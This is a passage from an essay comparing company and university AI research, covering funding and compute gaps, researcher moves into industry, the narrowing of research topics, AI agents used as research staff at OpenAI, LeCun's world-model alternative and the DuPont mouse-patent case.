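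A small group can sustain an unpopular line of research for years, as the neural-network groups did before 2012, because it costs little and can continue without showing growth. But it cannot expand quickly when the research starts to work.

### The gap in money and computing power

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson described companies' growing dominance of both the inputs and the outputs of AI research. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power used to train notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude, with companies' models using the most. The gap between companies and universities has since become hard to express as a ratio, because only one of the 2025 models came from a university alone and an average for each sector would mean little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing the size of several of their largest models, so outsiders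 have to estimate training computation from the hardware and how long it ran.

Anthropic has $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing not included in that total. Most of the committed money will go into infrastructure, and about $448 billion of it is due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). That is more than $100 billion a year for one company, compared with the $117.7 billion that all American universities together spent on research in every subject in the 2024 fiscal year.

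The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because companies will use many of these machines to answer customers' questions rather than to run experiments. Even if only a tenth of the money went to research, that would be over $10 billion a year, which no university could come close to spending.

Anthropic says in its filing, quoted by Rubio-Licht, that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations and that much of its revenue does not come from long-term contracts. If customers left, it would still owe money for the machines. A company in that position has a strong reason to keep improving the kind of model it already sells. The machines would also run other methods that need a lot of computation, but they would be little help to an approach that needs hardly any.

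### Following 42,000 researchers

Until recently, most evidence on the movement of AI researchers came from surveys or from the affiliations printed on their papers. Many researchers who join companies stop publishing and so disappear from the affiliation data. Akcigit and colleagues solved this by linking the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to employment records held by the US Census Bureau.

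They took authors' names and institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. Because many people share a name, they looked for people with that name living within 50 miles of the institution, then checked which of them had worked there within two years of the paper's date. This matched 63% of the paper-and-author pairs. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the field in which that person had published most was AI or a neighbouring subject. The employment records come from state unemployment insurance, cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs and include quarterly earnings.

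| | 2001 or nearest | 2019 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI researchers in industry | 48% | 68% |
| Industry's share of AI papers | 27% | 32% |
| Industry's share of AI patents | 86% | 95% |
| Earnings at the 99th percentile, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Earnings at the 99th percentile, universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The first row counts every employer other than a university or similar school as "industry", so a computer scientist who moves to a hospital counts as having joined industry. This overstates companies' share. But the data include only people who have published at least one paper, which leaves out many company engineers and understates the share.

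The pay gap at the top grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million a year, in 2015 dollars, and the true gap is probably wider because the records omit unexercised share options. The gap grew by 400% in AI, compared with 75% among scientists in general. Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation, partly because the growing field took in more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less. Professors did not necessarily take a pay cut of that size.

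Departures rose along with company pay. About 2.2% of university AI researchers left for industry each year at the start of the 2010s and 3.4% by the early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Among researchers under 40, moves to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year after 2017, while moves to other firms stayed flat. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which improves steadily with more data and computation. The transformer may have drawn young researchers to the firms with the most data and computing power, although the timing alone cannot prove it.

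### What changes when a researcher moves

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from universities to industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. They followed both groups from three years before the move to three years after. Relative to those who changed universities, those who went to industry ended up writing 65% fewer papers and obtaining 530% more patents a year.

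Both figures are relative to researchers who stayed in universities. For example, if those who stayed went from four papers a year to five, a 65% shortfall would mean that those who left published 1.75. The increase in patents also starts from a low base. The chance that a researcher would patent anything in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing anything fell by 30 points, or about a third.

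These changes might come from the job or from the kind of person who takes it. Comparing two groups of movers avoids one source of bias, because people who change jobs may be more ambitious, or less happy, than colleagues who stay. The two groups' output also followed similar paths before the move, so companies do not seem to have picked people whose publishing was already in decline.

The comparison can't remove the effect of researchers choosing where to go. A researcher who has lost interest in papers and wants to build a product will probably go to a company, and would have published less wherever they worked. Companies also choose whom to hire. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu found that having a paper accepted by a leading conference makes a move to a large technology company more likely, so those who leave may differ in ability from those who move between universities. The 65% drop is therefore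 best read as the combined effect of changing jobs and changing plans. Much of it is probably due to the job, since managers decide what gets published and the drop comes so soon after the move, but some of the missing papers would not have been written even if all these researchers had stayed at universities.

Fewer papers do not mean that research slowed down, because some of the work went into patents and products, and outsiders cannot count some of it. The moves in the study also took place before ChatGPT made language models a mass-market product, so the effect of joining a frontier lab today could be quite different.

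### When more money brings faster discovery

Money speeds up research most when people know what to do next and the obstacle is the amount of work. A company with a network design that improves with size can buy more chips, collect more data and run many experiments at once. Money helps much less when nobody knows what the missing idea is.

Suppose an approach has an even chance of being a dead end and, if it is sound, each team working on it has a 10% chance of finding the missing step within a year. One team then has a 5% chance of success, ten teams have 33% and twenty have 44%. Adding teams can never raise the chance above 50%, because they all fail if the approach is wrong. Splitting the twenty teams between two unrelated approaches of this kind raises the chance that at least one works to 55%, an advantage that a manager gives up by assigning everyone to one goal.

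Google was using 16,000 processors for neural network research in 2011, but the breakthrough, AlexNet, came from the University of Toronto in 2012. Google could then expand the method much faster than a university could have.

However, the line between discovery and scaling is not always clear. Researchers learned new things about neural networks by scaling up known methods. Some effects appear only in large models, so researchers who cannot train such models cannot find them. Companies also develop new methods, such as the transformer.

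Small budgets still achieve a good deal. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer adjustable weights than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several tests. The institute achieved this by carefully choosing and cleaning its training data. Catching up is easier than going first, as Bell Laboratories knew when it kept the transistor secret, so this is not evidence that a small team could have led. It does suggest that teams willing to arrive later can achieve, for less money, some of what companies achieve with computing power.

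### AI agents as research staff

Since 2025, companies have also been able to add to their workforce with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, measures how much the company's own researchers rely on agents. In October, the agents completed without help 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

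The agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Researchers who learn which jobs an agent does well will get a higher success rate from the same agent.

The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, nearly seven times what the average university AI researcher earned in 2021. These figures are based on list prices, which a university group would have to pay, while running the agents costs OpenAI less. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the growth in total use by fitting a trend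 to the company's figures, though part of the increase reflects a switch to more expensive models.

OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the product.

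The effect on the speed of the research itself is less certain. If coding, testing and monitoring took up half of a project's time, agents that did all of it instantly would only double its speed, because people would still have to do the other half. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, planning was a small part of what agents did in OpenAI's earlier figures, from September. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the researchers also had much more computing power by then, and OpenAI could not separate its effect from that of the agents.

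The best outside estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment, that Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from the published version, and that progress may be slower on research whose goals are harder to define.

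People at OpenAI still complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's main models of 2026, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, agents will help with the search for missing ideas as well as the routine work, and a company could buy ideas that so far have come mostly from people.

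### What hurrying costs

University scientists also race, though for credit rather than customers, because credit goes to whoever publishes first. Suppose a team could publish now and earn 60 units of credit, or spend six more months on checks and earn 80. If it has no rivals, it should wait. If a rival might publish first and halve its credit, the expected credit from waiting is 80 minus 40 times the chance of that happening, so the team should publish now whenever that chance is above one half. It would still prefer to wait if the rival waited too. The same logic applies to companies and helps explain why Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked AI companies in general to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

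In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested this reasoning in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores measure quality independently of anyone's opinion of the topic. Hill and Stein also estimated how important each structure looked at the start of the research, using facts scientists would have known then, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

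Structures near the top of this scale of importance (the 90th percentile) were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom (the 10th). Teams finished the more important structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To test whether important proteins are just harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who publish only about a fifth of them in journals. These groups have much less reason to race. Their work was also somewhat worse on important proteins, but the drop was smaller. The difference between the two drops, 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the harm done by competition, though they think it understates the harm. In their survey experiment, scientists from several fields who were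 told to imagine more competition said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

By one common standard, about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too coarse for designing drugs. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total since 1971. The net loss may be smaller, because this estimate leaves out the value of having a rough structure a few months earlier.

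The archive includes both university and company laboratories that raced to be first, and the study does not establish which were worse. It shows that taking research out of the market is not enough to stop people from rushing. The groups that took more care were publicly funded, but they differed from university laboratories because their task did not depend on being first.

Races also duplicate work. Hill and Stein's earlier article, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish than the winners. Most races therefore end with two teams producing the same result, although the second can be used to check the first.

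Speed can lower quality in companies as well. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Quick corrections like these take little effort, and many of the other results came with proofs that a computer can check. Most of the work that agents do inside a company has no such proof, so researchers will have to spend more time finding out which parts are right as agents produce more of it.

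## How university and company research in AI differ in direction

Companies can advance a chosen line of AI research much faster than universities. If they also decide which lines the whole field pursues, good alternatives may go untried. Several groups have looked for signs of this in papers, patents and careers. Most of their data end between 2020 and 2022, so their findings mainly apply to the field before ChatGPT.

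### Attention and novelty

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI conference papers published between 1995 and 2020. Company papers received more attention. Among papers published in 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be in the most cited tenth five years later. University papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways, and in 2020 their median atypicality was 2.8 times that of company papers.

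Both differences remained after adjustments for subfield, team size and the authors' experience and citation records. But atypicality has no natural unit, so the ratio does not mean that university papers contain 2.8 times as many new ideas. One of the highly atypical papers combined Bayesian statistics, neural networks and chest X-rays. Such a paper can be original without proposing a different way to build AI.

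In most sciences, very novel papers receive few citations at first but catch up later. Liang and colleagues found no such catch-up among university AI papers. They suggest that the field may move so fast that an overlooked paper is out of date before anyone discovers it.

Companies were furthest ahead in building leading models. In a set of 173 well-known language and vision models, company teams produced 25 of the models from 2022 and university teams produced two. To qualify, a model needed at least 1,000 citations, the best performance of its time and use in large projects. The set covers successes that are expensive to achieve and leaves out cheap experiments with promising new designs.

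The novelty gap looks smaller in language processing. Zhao and colleagues studied 17,783 papers from three leading conferences and 25,305 American patents, all from 2000 to 2022. On their text-based measure of novelty, university papers averaged 0.101 and company papers 0.099, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for factors such as team size. University papers had 23% higher odds of being in the most novel tenth, so if 10% of company papers were in this group, about 12% of university papers would be. The evidence for this is weak, and the difference could be due to chance.

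For patents, the universities' odds were 45% higher and the evidence was stronger. But universities had only 470 patents, less than 2% of the total. Universities may patent only their more unusual ideas, while companies also patent many small improvements.

University and company research was also novel in different ways. Companies made more unusual combinations involving datasets, while universities paired tools and performance measures in more unusual ways. The two did not differ significantly in papers that combined one method with another. Companies have more data than universities, so at least part of this pattern probably reflects the resources each has rather than how adventurous its scientists are.

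### The range of topics

A field can become narrower even while its papers remain novel, if each paper adds something different to the same basic method. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, therefore examined the range of topics across the whole field, using AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) up to August 2020. They used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the work was spread across topics and how different the topics were from one another.

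By most of the study's measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 as deep learning spread to new uses, then stopped rising in 2017. It may then have begun to fall, but the evidence for this is less consistent.

Papers with at least one company author covered a narrower range of topics than the rest. Klinger and colleagues found this on every measure they used, even when they compared random samples of 1,000 papers from each group to rule out an effect of group size. Companies did relatively more work on language, computer vision, online recommendations, advertising and hardware for deep learning. Other researchers did relatively more on health, law, ethics and methods outside deep learning.

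The difference was less clear between individual organisations. After adjustment for the number of papers, most estimates still showed companies' research as narrower, but many were too imprecise to rule out chance. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, in the same group as Google and Microsoft. These universities also work with companies more than most universities do. The companies may have influenced them, or both may have been drawn to the most popular problems. Much of the field's variety seems to come from smaller universities.

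CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that large technology companies often concentrate on very different parts of AI. These differences do not seem to have made company research broad overall, since the samples of 1,000 papers combined the work of many companies and were still less diverse.

This evidence doesn't prove that companies caused the levelling-off after 2017. They accounted for only about a tenth of contributions to AI preprints, so they could not have narrowed the field very much without influencing other researchers. Such influence is plausible, because papers with company authors received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for the rest, and were still cited more after adjustment for topic. But Klinger and colleagues did not test whether researchers who cite or work with companies then change what they study.

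These measures also depend on each topic's share of the field, which can shrink while the topic grows. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected 12,520 preprints from one large AI category for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025, with universities still contributing the most. If a minority method's share had halved from 10% to 5% over that time, the method would look squeezed out even though its output had risen from about 1,250 papers to 2,240.

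### Why the studies disagree about disruption

The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a work instead of the research it built on. Liang and colleagues found that company papers scored 42% higher on average than university papers. Chow and Poon, in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project at the University of Hong Kong, found that university papers were more likely to be among the most disruptive tenth. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved from universities to companies. Wu and colleagues report from the same study that it also became less disruptive.

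| Study | Data | What it compared | Result for disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | AI conference papers up to 2020 | Average scores | Companies 42% higher |
| Chow and Poon | 399,881 AI papers, 2010 to 2021 | Chance of being in the top tenth | Universities 10.3%, companies 7.8% |
| Jurowetzki and colleagues | 1.7 million AI papers and 143,000 researchers, 2000 to 2021 | Work after a move to industry | Lower after the move |

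The 42% difference is small in absolute terms, because disruption scores are usually close to zero. The average for all of science was 0.03 in 2016, according to one study in Wu and colleagues' inventory. If university AI papers scored 0.03, company papers would score about 0.043, on a scale from −1 to 1. Liang and colleagues adjusted their citation and atypicality results for subfield and team size, but the 42% is a plain average.

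The index also depends on how often a paper's references are cited. Suppose 60 later papers cite only a new paper, 40 cite both it and its references, and 100 cite only the references. The score is then 0.1. If another 9,900 papers cite only the references, the score drops to 0.002, although the citations to the new paper are the same. Papers in less popular areas of AI therefore have a better chance of a high score than papers on popular methods. This may help to explain why universities did better in the Hong Kong study, which covered a much broader range of publications than the main conferences.

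The results on people who change jobs can be true even if company papers score higher on average. Suppose university researchers average 10 on some measure of quality, and companies hire people who average 20. If the recruits fall to 15 after the move, company papers will still score higher than university papers. Companies seem to recruit this way, since Jurowetzki and colleagues found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave.

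The effect of a move may also change over time. The group's earlier study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found that researchers' citations rose after they joined a company, then declined the longer they stayed. This may be because newcomers first use the company's computers to turn ideas they developed at a university into papers, and later work on products.

A disruptive paper does not necessarily take a field in a new direction. Liang and colleagues suggest that company papers may score well on disruption because they often introduce new neural-network designs that make earlier ones obsolete. If everyone stops citing the old design, the new one gets a high score, but both belong to deep learning. Wu and colleagues list a study of 646,100 AI papers in which disruption declined until 2014 and then rose sharply as deep learning took over. Diversity of topics stopped growing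 only a few years later. A field can therefore replace its tools quickly while exploring fewer alternatives, so the topic studies are a better guide to its direction than disruption scores.

### What published work cannot show

All of these studies depend on what researchers choose to publish, and Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers publish far less after they move to industry.

Missing papers could distort the comparison in either direction. A company will look narrower than it is if it tries ten methods and publishes only the two that work, but broader if it publishes its side projects and keeps its main language-model research secret. Klinger and colleagues thought the missing company work was mostly applied, and that including it would have made companies look even narrower. That was a reasonable guess in 2020, but frontier labs now also withhold important details of how they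 train their models.

Counting papers also gives every project the same weight, so a student's experiment on one graphics card counts as much as a training run on thousands of them. If a minority method accounted for a fifth of the papers but a thousandth of the computing power, the field would look fairly diverse when measured by papers but almost entirely committed to one method when measured by computing power. The best evidence would be a breakdown of each company's research computing by method, which outsiders do not have.

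### How a successful method attracts more support

A method that gets ahead early can stay ahead even if another would eventually be better. Suppose method A scores 60 on some test and gains one point for every $10 million spent on it. Method B scores only 40 but would gain two points for the same money. A funder with $100 million a year can raise A to 70 or B to 60 in the first year, and will choose A if it wants the best result that year. The next year it can raise A to 80 or B to 60, so A looks even better. But three years of spending on B would have raised it to 100, compared with 90 for A.

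In reality, nobody knows B's rate of improvement in advance, and finding out costs money. A group that pays for this research may gain little, because others can copy the method once it works. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative. Arrow's problem of weak appropriability therefore also applies to the choice of method.

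Hardware adds to deep learning's advantage. Deep learning won what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls a "hardware lottery" when chips made for games turned out to suit it. Its success then attracted money for more data and for computers designed around it. A method that needs a different kind of calculation now has to run on machines built for deep learning, so it may look slow even if it would perform well on hardware designed for it.

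Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, can have a similar effect. A new method that nobody has yet scaled up will usually score worse than one with ten years of engineering behind it, although the ImageNet competition did help neural networks. A test made up of written questions also favours systems that learn from text.

Investors and customers then reward whatever already works, and a company with years of computing bills to pay cannot easily ignore them.

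Universities have reasons to follow companies' lead in AI research. Companies release free code and trained models that make the dominant method the easiest to work with, and students who learn it can get well-paid jobs. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes an earlier study of 10,000 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, in which university papers took up fashionable topics about two years after company papers did. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) found that university and company work on language processing had become more alike, particularly after major changes in technology.

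University research in AI still differs from company research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,250 AI papers with published code. Teams that mixed university and company researchers tended to adopt company practices and did better with their papers and code, while purely academic teams still worked quite differently. Maganur and Kejriwal found that joint papers were rarer than they would be if researchers chose their co-authors at random. Some shortfall is to be expected, since most people work with close colleagues, but the finding does suggest that many university researchers still work apart from companies.

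### The case for concentrating on one method

If one method works far better than the others, it makes sense for most researchers to use it. They can then share tools, compare results and build on one another's improvements. Klinger and colleagues accept that some variety in methods may be of little use, because it may only show that some academics are slow to change or lack the skills and equipment to use the best ones.

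Whether an alternative deserves support depends on its chance of success and how much benefit success would bring. Suppose a field has 100 research teams, and each team working on the main method produces a benefit of 1. Moving ten teams to an alternative with a 1% chance of working would give up a benefit of 10, so the test is worthwhile only if success would bring a benefit of more than 1,000. A benefit that large is unlikely for most alternatives, but it is plausible for one that might lead to a much more capable or much safer kind of AI.

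The same example shows that a field can explore alternatives while still concentrating on the main method, since 90 of the 100 teams keep working on it. An early test usually needs less than a tenth of a field's resources. Later stages are harder to fund, because a method that works on a small scale may need a very expensive trial to show whether it can compete.

Klinger and colleagues give several reasons for continuing research on other methods. Another method may be needed if the main one turns out to have a serious flaw, or may suit users whom the main one serves badly, such as hospitals that need to know how a system reached its decision. Old methods can also become useful when combined with new ones. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a much older technique for searching through possible moves.

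### Large language models as a textbook position

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text by training on an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software. Few specialists would now dispute that these models are the most useful general AI systems available. That view is easy to confuse with a different one, that improving and enlarging the models will lead to AGI.

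The second belief may be a textbook position held mainly by companies. It was not the majority view among academics in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them at universities, for a report published that March. Of those surveyed, 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Companies were meanwhile spending most of their money on the approach these researchers doubted. This reverses the situation of the 2000s, when academic reviewers rejected neural-network papers because training was not a convex problem.

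Language models have improved a lot since that survey, so some respondents may have changed their minds. The question has also become less clear, because "existing approaches" now include much more than predicting text.

Company researchers who disagree with their employer's direction can lose their positions, a risk from which tenure largely protects professors. Klinger and colleagues describe the case of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research on AI ethics and co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The paper argued, among other things, that work on ever larger models was drawing effort away from research that needed fewer resources. Google opposed its publication, and both researchers lost their positions in the dispute that followed, although Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

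### Dissenters with investors

Yann LeCun, who kept working on neural networks when reviewers rejected them, is now one of the best-known critics of relying on language models. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, and left at the end of 2025 to start a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence.

One of LeCun's arguments, that small errors accumulate, has failed in its simple form. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, but models now check and revise their own work. One of Anthropic's models found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT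 without human help.

Another argument is that text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing the physical world. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The child has learned how objects move and fall, which people rarely write down. Success in mathematics does not answer this argument. However, much of what a child sees is repetitive, and companies can train their models on images and video as well as text.

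LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings. His design turns each scene into a numerical summary and learns to predict the summary of a part it has not seen, because predicting every pixel of a video would waste computation on details such as the movement of individual leaves. To plan, the system predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the one that should bring it closest to its goal.

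Meta released V-JEPA 2, an early demonstration of the method, in June 2025. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on just 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up and moving unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This shows that the method can learn something useful about the physical world from very little robot data. V-JEPA 2 is still far from a robot that could run a household, and the result does not rule out a language model learning the same skill.

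In March 2026 LeCun's company raised about $1 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation from investors including venture capital funds and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind and also raised about $1 billion in 2026, for a company called Ineffable Intelligence. Silver wants AI systems to learn mainly by trial and error instead of from human writing. An earlier program from Silver's group, AlphaZero, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, but success is much harder to define for most other tasks.

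These cases support the view that companies can be good places for dissent, because a few convinced investors are enough to fund it. No ordinary research grant comes close to $1 billion, though even that is small beside what Anthropic has committed to infrastructure. But LeCun and Silver were already famous, and an unknown researcher with the same ideas would have found it much harder to raise the money. Meta also paid for LeCun's research for years while building its own language models, so a large company can support both lines of research for a time.

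### What would count as vindication

Comparing how fast a new method and the best language model improve as their budgets grow is fairer and more informative than a single comparison, because the new method starts with less money and engineering. Suppose a language model scores 50, 60 and 70 on a test with budgets of 1, 10 and 100, while an alternative scores 20, 40 and 60. The alternative scores lower at every budget, but it gains twice as much from each tenfold increase. If both trends continued, they would have equal scores at a budget of 1,000, and the alternative would be ahead at 10,000. Trends often do not continue, so these results would justify a larger trial but not a change of direction for the whole field.

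LeCun would have a strong case if a world model learned a wide range of physical tasks from much less data than a language model needed, on tests both sides had agreed to beforehand. Slower progress in language models would be weaker support, because it would show that the main method had limits but not that world models could overcome them.

The companies would have a strong case if systems built around language models learned the same physical tasks at a similar cost without using LeCun's method. High revenue would not be enough, since a product can be very profitable without leading to AGI. The failure of LeCun's company would not settle the question either, because start-ups fail for many reasons. Companies can also disband teams whose technology works, as AT&T did with its neural-network team.

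The most likely outcome is that a frontier lab adds a world model to a language model, as AlphaGo combined neural networks with search. This may also be the hardest outcome to judge, because both sides would claim the credit. A fair way to divide it would be to remove each part in turn and measure how much worse the system became.

Showing that companies had narrowed the field too much would require evidence that an alternative could have succeeded earlier with a reasonable amount of support. Even a clear win for the alternative would not be enough, because it might work only on powerful chips that companies had developed and bought for language models. In that case, the years of concentration on language models would have helped make it possible, much as the video game market funded the development of the chips that trained AlexNet.

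## What publishing, patents and secrecy do to later research

A researcher who wants to try an alternative usually has to build on other people's results and tools. The owner of a tool may let anyone use it, or may patent it and decide who gets a licence. If the owner keeps it secret, outsiders may not know it exists.

Even a modest charge can stop exploratory work. Suppose an experiment costs 3 and has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 100. The expected gain is 2, so a laboratory should try it, but not if it must first spend 4 to get permission to use a tool. A laboratory planning ten such experiments would still go ahead, because it spends the 4 only once and expects to gain 20 before that expense. Access costs therefore fall hardest on newcomers with a single unusual idea, and they can reduce the number of directions researchers in a field explore, even if the established groups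 keep working.

Restricting access doesn't always benefit the owner either. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) shows this with a simple model. Suppose a discovery will earn its owner 50 if somebody develops it further, and there is a 30% chance of this under tight control. Easier terms might cut the owner's share to 40 but raise the chance to 50%, increasing the expected income from 15 to 20. If they raised the chance only to 35%, the expected income would fall to 14. Easier terms therefore benefit the owner when they attract enough people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on the discovery.

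### DuPont's patents on engineered mice

In the 1980s biologists learned to alter chosen genes in mice, which made the animals much more useful for studying human disease. Capecchi's method, which the grant reviewers had doubted, produced "knock-out" mice, in which a chosen gene no longer works. Philip Leder of Harvard University, with some funding from the chemical company DuPont, developed Oncomice, which carry added genes that make them prone to cancer. DuPont's own scientists developed Cre-lox, a method for changing a gene only in particular tissues. Researchers can use it, for example, to switch off a gene in the liver even if the mouse needs that gene elsewhere to survive.

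Patents covered all three methods. The University of Utah never enforced the patent on knock-out mice, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit in Maine that breeds research mice, supplied these mice roughly at cost. DuPont controlled the other two patents and required a licence. Researchers who signed had to report their progress to DuPont every year and limit informal exchanges of mice. They also had to give DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product that came from their work, a condition known as a reach-through right.

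Very few universities or researchers signed. Some scientists tried and failed to overturn the patents. Others exchanged mice against their universities' advice, and researchers who had made a Cre-lox mouse often wanted co-authorship in return for sharing it. In 1992 the head of the Jackson Laboratory announced that the laboratory would distribute Oncomice without DuPont's permission, but it did not supply Cre-lox mice. Making a new mouse from scratch took at least eighteen months and could still infringe the patent.

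The NIH eventually negotiated two agreements with DuPont, one for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and one for Oncomice in July 1999. Academic researchers could then get either kind by completing a one-page form and paying a small fee for the animals, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont gave up its royalties and reach-through rights on this research.

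### A comparison with mice that were already open

The agreements did not affect knock-out mice, so economists could use those mice for comparison. Murray and colleagues followed 2,171 kinds of mice, each introduced in a scientific article between 1987 and 1998. Of these, 28 were Cre-lox mice, 102 were Oncomice, 1,895 were knock-out mice and 146 had natural mutations. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so the 432,083 later citations show roughly who used each mouse and what for.

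The method compares changes in citations rather than their levels. Suppose annual citations to a typical knock-out mouse fell from 20 to 16 as it aged, while citations to a Cre-lox mouse of the same age rose from 10 to 12. Without the agreement, citations to the Cre-lox mouse would probably also have fallen by a fifth, to 8, so the agreement would have raised them by 50%.

In the real data, the agreement raised citations to Cre-lox mice by 47% and to Oncomice, which had been easier to get beforehand, by 27%. Across both kinds, the increase was 30%, growing from 22% in the first few years to 43% later. Most of the new work came from people who had not used that mouse before, and it took the research into new subjects.

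| What the citing articles had in common with earlier ones | Change if new to that mouse | Change if already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (could be chance) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Subject keywords | +26% | −7% (could be chance) |

Only the number of new keywords increased. If laboratories had simply done more of the same work, the number of familiar keywords would have risen too. The archiving service chose the keywords, so scientists could not make their work look more original by picking unusual ones.

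The two agreements also affected different kinds of research. Citations to Cre-lox mice in basic research journals more than doubled, while those in applied journals did not change. For Oncomice, citations in applied journals rose by 57% and those in basic journals did not change significantly. This makes sense because basic researchers could already get Oncomice from the Jackson Laboratory, so the Oncomice agreement mainly removed DuPont's claim on future products, which mattered most to people close to developing one.

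The 47% estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 28 mice, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 84%. Some scientists probably also switched from knock-out to Cre-lox mice, which would have raised citations for Cre-lox mice and lowered them for knock-out mice, making the effect look larger than it was. Murray and colleagues think that researchers deterred by the licence were working on something else in the meantime. The study is therefore better evidence that access changes the direction of research than that biologists did 47% more research overall.

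University scientists were already free to choose their research problems, and the agreements gave them no new decision rights. But that freedom was less useful while DuPont controlled a tool they needed.

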